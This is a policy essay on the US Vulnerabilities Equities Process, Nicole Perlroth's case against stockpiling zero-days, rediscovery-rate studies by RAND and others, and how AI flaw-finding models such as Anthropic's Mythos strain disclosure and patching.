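Some former intelligence officers think the whole process is pointless. Dave Aitel, who also disputed the Baltimore story, and Matt Tait argued there was no clear evidence that Russia and China hold the same zero-days as the United States. If they do not, the NSA loses a tool when it discloses a flaw without depriving its rivals of one, so Perlroth's argument depends on the overlap being substantial.

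Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) used unusually good data on this. The RAND Corporation, the research institute where they worked, got access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from a supplier they called BUSBY. The collection ran from 2002 to 2016, and the public still did not know about more than half of the flaws. Ablon and Bogart checked when each of the others had become public.

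On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years. In a typical one-year period, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection. The share was under 1% for 90-day periods and 40% over the full 14 years.

The 5.7% figure is probably too low for the yearly risk that a secret flaw becomes public, even in RAND's own data. At that rate, about 8% or 9% of exploits would be gone after a year and a half, but a quarter were. The survival figures, including the 6.9 years often quoted alongside the 5.7%, fit a yearly rate of roughly 14% to 17% better. One likely reason for the gap is that the 5.7% is a median, which a few years with high rates hardly move, and the rate varied a great deal from year to year. Some flaws may also have become public because the people who found them chose to publish.

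Healey assumed when he estimated the size of the stockpile that half of all unused zero-days would be worthless after about 12 months. If three-quarters of them last longer than 18 months, the stockpile could be larger than he thought, though that depends on how quickly the agencies use up their flaws.

The second 2017 study, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, looked at flaws that researchers had reported publicly and found a higher rate of rediscovery. Much of the difference probably comes from who found the flaws in each study. People who report flaws to software makers, often for rewards, tend to search the same popular products with similar tools, so they often find the same flaws. Many use fuzzing, which feeds a program huge amounts of automatically generated input until something breaks. Ablon and Bogart suggest that exploit developers rely more on reading code by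 hand and so find different flaws. In their joint talk, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr and Ablon (2017) presented the RAND rate as the overlap between private and public knowledge, which differs from the overlap between two public researchers.

RAND's sample is closer to what an intelligence agency would hold, but it comes from one supplier. Flaws the supplier had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, though that figure is uncertain because it comes from a subset of an already small collection. If it is even roughly right, flaws from the market Perlroth investigated are the most likely to be found by others. These are also the flaws an agency can keep from the board by signing a nondisclosure agreement.

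Neither study could observe an adversary who finds a flaw and keeps quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of stockpiling worry most about secret rediscovery by foreign spies, whereas RAND measured how often flaws became public. A Russian agency that finds an American zero-day will not announce it, so the true rate of rediscovery must be higher than the public one. But many of the people who make flaws public are trying to get them fixed, so the rate at which enemies find them could still be lower than the public rate.

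Both studies are also old. RAND's data end in March 2016, long before AI models could find flaws at scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is now measurably changing the pace of discovery, and Daniel and Healey argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the VEP must therefore change. The 2017 rates are best treated as a baseline.

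### From a yearly rate to the risk of a stockpile

Suppose that each secret flaw has the same chance *r* of rediscovery every year. The chance that one flaw gets through a year unfound is then 1 − *r*. For *n* flaws all to get through *t* years, this has to happen *n* × *t* times, so the chance that somebody finds at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *r*)^(*n* × *t*)

The table uses RAND's 5.7% and a higher rate of 15%, which is about what RAND's survival figures imply.

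| Yearly rate | One flaw kept for one year | One flaw kept for five years | At least one of 50 flaws in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 5.7% | 25% | 95% |
| 15% | 15% | 56% | Over 99.9% |

Supporters of stockpiling can point to the 5.7% in the first column. At that rate, if an agency finds a valuable flaw, uses it for a year and then tells the maker, there is about a 94% chance that no one else will have found it in that time. If the agency disclosed all 50 flaws at once, it would lose 50 tools to fix about three flaws that others would have found that year. Ablon and Bogart add that if software is full of flaws, fixing one does little to protect anyone, because an attacker can find another.

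Critics can point to the last column, which shows that a government with 50 secret flaws can be nearly certain that someone else will find at least one within the year. At a 15% annual rediscovery rate, it should expect others to find seven or eight. They can also exploit a flaw long before the government reconsiders keeping it secret. The exploit developers in RAND's data took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, while the board reviews its decisions once a year.

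Both use the arithmetic correctly, but the critic's 95% is less alarming than it looks. In a large enough stockpile, at least one rediscovery is almost certain at almost any rediscovery rate, and most flaws are not as dangerous as EternalBlue. The five-year column is more useful for policy because it shows that the risk depends heavily on how long an agency holds a flaw, which strengthens Perlroth's complaint about EternalBlue.

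The formula assumes a constant rate, but RAND's data suggest otherwise. Outsiders who found a flaw often did so within the first year, and they found flaws faster after 2008. A flaw that has survived for several years may therefore be safer than the table implies, unless the tools for finding flaws improve.

It also assumes that discoveries are independent. But a researcher who works out a new way of attacking a program may find several related flaws in a month, so quiet years and very bad years are both more likely than the table suggests. Theft violates the assumption even more, because a thief who gets into the stockpile can take many exploits at once, as the Shadow Brokers' releases showed.

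## Defense-first policy and AI models that find software flaws

Perlroth's proposals amount to a defense-first policy, in which agencies disclose flaws by default and must justify any exception. She made most of them in 2021 and 2022, before AI models could find serious flaws in large numbers. The models make it harder to keep a flaw secret, which strengthens her argument. But they have also found more flaws than software makers can patch quickly, and disclosure only helps if someone writes the patch and people install it.

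### What Perlroth would change

Perlroth has said more about the VEP's problems than about how to fix them. Two changes would answer her complaints, though she did not propose them in her talk at UVA Law. A two-year limit on keeping flaws in widely used software secret would have required the NSA to tell Microsoft about EternalBlue by 2014. A yearly count of the flaws kept secret would let outsiders see whether the process favors secrecy or disclosure.

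She was more specific about breach reporting, which she called the "lowest hanging fruit". In 2020 Russian spies used software from the American company SolarWinds to get into its customers' networks. The victims had no legal duty to tell anyone unless the hackers had accessed personal data. The public found out because the security firm Mandiant, itself a victim, chose to disclose the breach. Perlroth wanted a law requiring companies to report break-ins and protecting those that do from class-action lawsuits, which she thinks their lawyers fear most. She seems less worried about how investors would react. After she exposed Home Depot's security failures in detail, the company's share price dipped slightly and then kept climbing. Congress passed a reporting law for critical infrastructure in March 2022, weeks after her talk, and left CISA to write the detailed rules.

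Perlroth also wants minimum security standards for the private companies that run pipelines, power grids and water systems, covering ordinary measures such as two-factor logins, strong passwords and checking the network for unusual activity. She called ransomware "a little bit of a blessing in disguise" because it gets company directors to ask about these measures, but she expects Congress to act only after serious attacks on infrastructure. She thinks the countries that do best in future conflicts will resemble "a digital Israel", able to keep basic services running while hostile neighbors attack them.

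Her other proposals concern the trade in hacking skills and tools. The blogger connor11528, in *How the United States Lost to Hackers*, quotes a *Times* essay from February 2021 in which she called for clear rules to stop former NSA employees from doing "the dirty work for other governments". She also welcomed the Biden administration's blacklisting of NSO Group, an Israeli company that sold phone spyware to governments, but noted that new Israeli firms were already replacing it.

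Only the changes to the VEP would take flaws away from American spy agencies. Someone who thinks the NSA should keep every flaw it finds could still support breach reporting and standards for power companies.

### The case for offense

A government often has to get into a phone or a network to learn what a terrorist or a foreign general is planning, and a flaw that nobody else knows about may be the only way in. Perlroth does not deny the value of such access, and she describes a working iPhone exploit as "an invisible ankle bracelet" on its target. Her point that Americans and their adversaries use the same software is also an argument for keeping flaws secret, because a Windows patch that protects an American hospital also closes the NSA's route into an Iranian ministry.

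Rivals would probably not follow an American example. Chinese researchers have to offer their zero-days to the state, and Perlroth said at UVA Law that a record number of zero-day attacks from China had followed. She was also doubtful about a "digital Geneva Convention", a treaty in which countries would promise not to hack each other's hospitals and power grids. American attacks come from Cyber Command and the intelligence agencies, so the U.S. government would be answerable for them. China often uses private citizens and Russia uses criminals, so both governments can deny involvement. If the United States cannot get its rivals to stop, it arguably has to compete. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, took this view in a June 2025 report that urged the U.S. government to get better at buying exploits to keep up with China.

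Spying can also help defenders, because an agency inside a rival's network may see an attack coming or identify the attackers afterwards. Perlroth was confident in blaming North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures because the intelligence agencies and private investigators had reached the same conclusion from separate evidence. The agencies have not said how much of their evidence came from hacking, but an agency with no access to North Korean computers would presumably have had less.

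In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a podcast discussion from spring 2026, Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, said that officials in such jobs have a duty to give the country's leaders options, and that a model able to find unknown flaws would provide many more. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises the AI company Anthropic, thought a state would do best to use such a model quietly. He considered hacking valuable mainly for slowly collecting information, and attacks that cause blackouts the exception.

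These are good reasons to keep some flaws secret, but an agency still has to decide how long to keep each one, and the NSA got that wrong with EternalBlue. These reasons also don't justify neglecting defense at home, since the NSA loses nothing when a water company turns on two-factor logins.

### Washington's priorities in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has moved further toward offense. Its cyber strategy centers on offensive operations, and CISA, the agency Perlroth advised, has lost about a third of its staff.

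Access to AI has followed a similar pattern. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and gave it to a limited group of organizations. The group had more than 40 members and did not include CISA, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, although Anthropic had briefed the agency beforehand. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Engineers Deploy Inside NSA to Run Mythos Cyber AI*, Axios reported in April that the NSA was using the model, and the *Financial Times* later reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to support it, potentially for operations against China and Iran. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* noted that this was happening while the government was fighting Anthropic in court.

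The administration's own cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told a conference in September 2026 that AI was exposing old flaws and that basic security had become critical (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). Perlroth would agree, and his statement is hard to reconcile with shrinking the agency that helps utilities and hospitals with basic security. Private companies do most of the country's cyber defense, so the staff cuts may matter less than they seem. But the case for offense doesn't require them, and a government that plans to keep more flaws secret has a greater need for people who can limit the damage when one leaks.

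### What Perlroth has said about AI

In a keynote at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Perlroth warned that "the threats are being automated by AI and deployed at scale" (Gonzales, 2025, *Former New York Times Cyber Reporter Issues Chilling Warning at Black Hat*). She said hackers were using AI to identify a company's most important systems, write convincing phishing messages and pressure ransomware victims. She also thought people could still steer the technology, though not for much longer.

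According to SecuritySenses' *Why the Biggest Breaches Still Come Down to the Basics*, she said at the same conference that she was terrified of fully automated zero-day attacks. She added that most breaches still result from basic failures. Brian Martin and Robert Graham had made a similar point to her in 2021, objecting that hackers rarely need zero-days.

In May 2026 Perlroth interviewed Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, on her podcast *To Catch a Thief* (2025). According to the show's description, Carlini said Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit flaws in some of the world's most hardened software with little human help. Perlroth pressed him on Anthropic's decision to hold the model back and on reports that unauthorized users might already have reached it. She also asked whether researchers with early access would become targets for foreign hackers. The episode's web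 page, *North Korea Didn't Invade. It Logged In*, calls resilience and recovery "the only strategy left". Rubrik, the data security company that co-produces the podcast, sells both, so the line should not be taken as Perlroth's own view.

Neither the coverage of the keynote nor the description of the interview mentions government stockpiles. Perlroth does not appear to have applied her argument about stockpiles to AI, so applying it here is an inference from her reasoning, and she might not accept all of it.

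### How quickly the models improved

An AI model first found a previously unknown flaw in 2024, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Through most of 2025, reported finds numbered in the single or double digits. Then Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found more than 500.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of software flaws. Some were 10 or 20 years old, and one was a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. Sulmeyer said there was silence on the other end when he talked to one of the original developers of some of the affected software. When Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 99% of the flaws still had no fix, according to CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*. For a time, Anthropic knew of far more unpatched flaws than the few dozen that Jason Healey thought the whole U.S. government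 was keeping in 2016. Anthropic meant to disclose them, but a thief could have exploited them before they were fixed.

Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which gave major software makers such as Apple and Google early access to the model so they could find and fix their own flaws first. Anthropic expects defenders to benefit most in the long run but concedes that attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly.

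Anthropic's competitor OpenAI also has models of this kind. Early users of both companies' latest models told Axios that the models work faster and at greater scale, and increasingly turn flaws into working exploits, but do not hack in entirely new ways. The speed and scale make it harder to keep a flaw secret, because a rival with no new ideas can still find it by searching more code.

### How long a flaw would stay secret

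More searching means more rediscovery, but nobody has published a rediscovery rate for the period since Mythos. The table compares the two older rates with an assumed rate of 50% a year, chosen to show what a large increase would do.

| Yearly rate | Chance that others find a flaw kept for five years | Time until that chance reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 25% | About 5 years |
| 15% | 56% | About 21 months |
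| 50% | 97% | About 5 months |

At a 50% annual rediscovery rate, others would find half of all retained flaws before the VEP board's first annual review, so the rules would need to require a much earlier review.

The rate could rise further if agencies and software companies search with the same AI models. RAND's figure may be low partly because people searched in different ways. If an NSA analyst and Apple both use Mythos to search Apple's software, they are likely to find some of the same flaws. The overlap would not be complete, because a skilled team can steer a model toward places that others neglect.

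The increase would also differ between products. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier expects models to do best on the kinds of software they saw most in training, such as browsers and the Linux operating system, and worst on industrial controls and medical devices. Flaws in the controls of power plants, which Perlroth worries about most, may therefore stay secret longer than flaws in a phone. Schneier adds that an attacker who knows such systems well could still get a lot out of a model.

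Defenders of stockpiling can reasonably reply that flaws that are easy to find are also easy to replace. An agency with 50 flaws would lose about 25 a year at the 50% rate, compared with three at RAND's, but the losses would matter little to it if its model found new ones every week. The public would still be worse off, because somebody else would have found each of those 25 flaws while the agency was keeping it secret. And if the agency can easily replace a flaw, it gives up less by disclosing it. Easy replacement is therefore a better argument for keeping flaws briefly than for keeping them as long as possible.

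A harder problem for Perlroth is that fixing 25 flaws may barely slow an attacker whose own model can find hundreds more. Ablon and Bogart made this point in 2017, and it is stronger if software contains far more flaws than people thought. In that case, disclosure makes a real difference only if software makers and users can fix flaws faster than attackers find new ones.

### Who will install all the patches?

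So far they have struggled to keep up. In March 2026, before the Mythos announcement, three security veterans, including Mandiant founder Kevin Mandia, warned that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*).

An early count from Anthropic, which the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer reviewed critically, shows that Mythos was finding flaws much faster than people could check them, let alone fix them. The model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed about 91%. Anthropic had disclosed 530, and makers had patched 75. The patch count is probably too low, because many makers were still within the usual 90 days for a fix and some patches come out without a public notice.

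Large companies can fix many flaws when they have to. Microsoft's September 2026 update fixed about 972, a record, including 112 critical ones (Schneier, 2026). Volunteers who maintain free software have a harder time. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* describes maintainers overwhelmed by AI-written reports, many from people who had not checked that the flaw was real. Some programs that pay for bug reports have closed or have banned AI-written reports, and sorting through these reports may soon delay patches for real flaws.

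Sulmeyer said the VEP is disappointing when the government warns a company about a flaw and the company does not hurry to fix it. Some old programs have no one to patch them, because their programmers have left and the maker has stopped supporting them. When a patch does exist, users still have to install it. Buchanan said infrastructure operators cannot shut down every week for an update, and some systems run for months or years without a break.

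All this makes Perlroth's call for infrastructure standards more urgent than her complaint about the VEP. If a water company takes a year to install a patch, it hardly matters to that company whether the NSA disclosed the flaw in January or June. Slow patching can even make disclosure risky, because attackers learn about flaws from patches, and AI also helps them do that faster. But slow patching is a poor reason to keep a Windows flaw secret, since Microsoft can patch Windows and many users install its updates automatically.

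### How a model differs from a stored exploit

Perlroth's argument also applies better to a single exploit than to a model. Microsoft's patch made EternalBlue useless against updated machines, but a stolen model would keep producing new exploits as long as there were flaws to find, and no patch could stop it. Stealing a model would therefore be worse than stealing any one exploit, so Perlroth was right to ask Carlini about unauthorized access.

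However, the same model also helps defenders, unlike a stored exploit. Withholding Mythos was not stockpiling in Perlroth's sense, because the company passed on the flaws the model found so that they could be fixed, whereas an agency that keeps an exploit secret leaves the flaw open. Releasing the model to everyone would have fit her principle poorly, and Buchanan thought it would clearly have favored attackers.

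Restricting access to a model like Mythos only works for a while. Buchanan pointed out that training such a model took a great deal of computing power, which limits who can copy it, but Semafor estimated that the best open-source models were less than a year behind the leading ones. The delay is useful if software makers patch flaws during it. If an agency collects flaws instead, many of them will become easy for others to discover when the next open model comes out.

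### Who decides on disclosure now?

When Mythos finds a flaw, Anthropic decides whom to tell and when. Buchanan called Glasswing one of the first attempts by a private company to run its own vulnerabilities equities process, and an almost multinational one. Eric Geller of Cybersecurity Dive thinks the government will depend more and more on technology companies as a result.

A company has some advantages over a government agency in handling software flaws. Anthropic does not need the flaws for spying, and it published figures for how many it had found, disclosed and seen patched, while the U.S. government does not publish how many it keeps. But Anthropic also sells its model and chooses who gets it first, and no law requires it to weigh the interests of a small hospital against those of a large customer. It also reportedly works with the NSA, and if its engineers there learn of a flaw in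 an iPhone, they presumably cannot tell Apple, even though Apple is a partner in Glasswing.

Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, wants governments to take a larger role. She argues in a June 2026 paper, whose abstract Schneier (2026) posted in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, that disclosure can no longer be piecemeal. She calls for governments, software makers and infrastructure operators to coordinate large-scale patching and invest in tools that repair flaws automatically. In the United States, CISA would be the obvious agency to organize this, which is another reason to regret its losses.

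It is unclear whether the VEP covers flaws that an agency finds with a commercial model. The 2017 charter applies to zero-days that an agency discovers or gets from a contractor, whatever the method, so a flaw that an NSA analyst found with Mythos should probably go to the board. But agencies can skip the review for flaws covered by a nondisclosure agreement, and a contract with an AI company could include one. Buchanan said in the spring that he did not know the details of Anthropic's arrangements with the government.

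Even if the rules apply, the board could not keep up with the number of flaws AI models find. It reportedly reviewed about 100 flaws in one year under Obama, with experts arguing over the difficult ones, and Opus 4.6 alone found five times as many. The board would need a standing rule for most cases. A defense-first rule would have the government report each flaw to the software's maker after a few weeks or months unless an agency won an exception. Without such a rule, the agency that found the flaws would in practice decide for itself whether to disclose them, as the NSA apparently did with EternalBlue.
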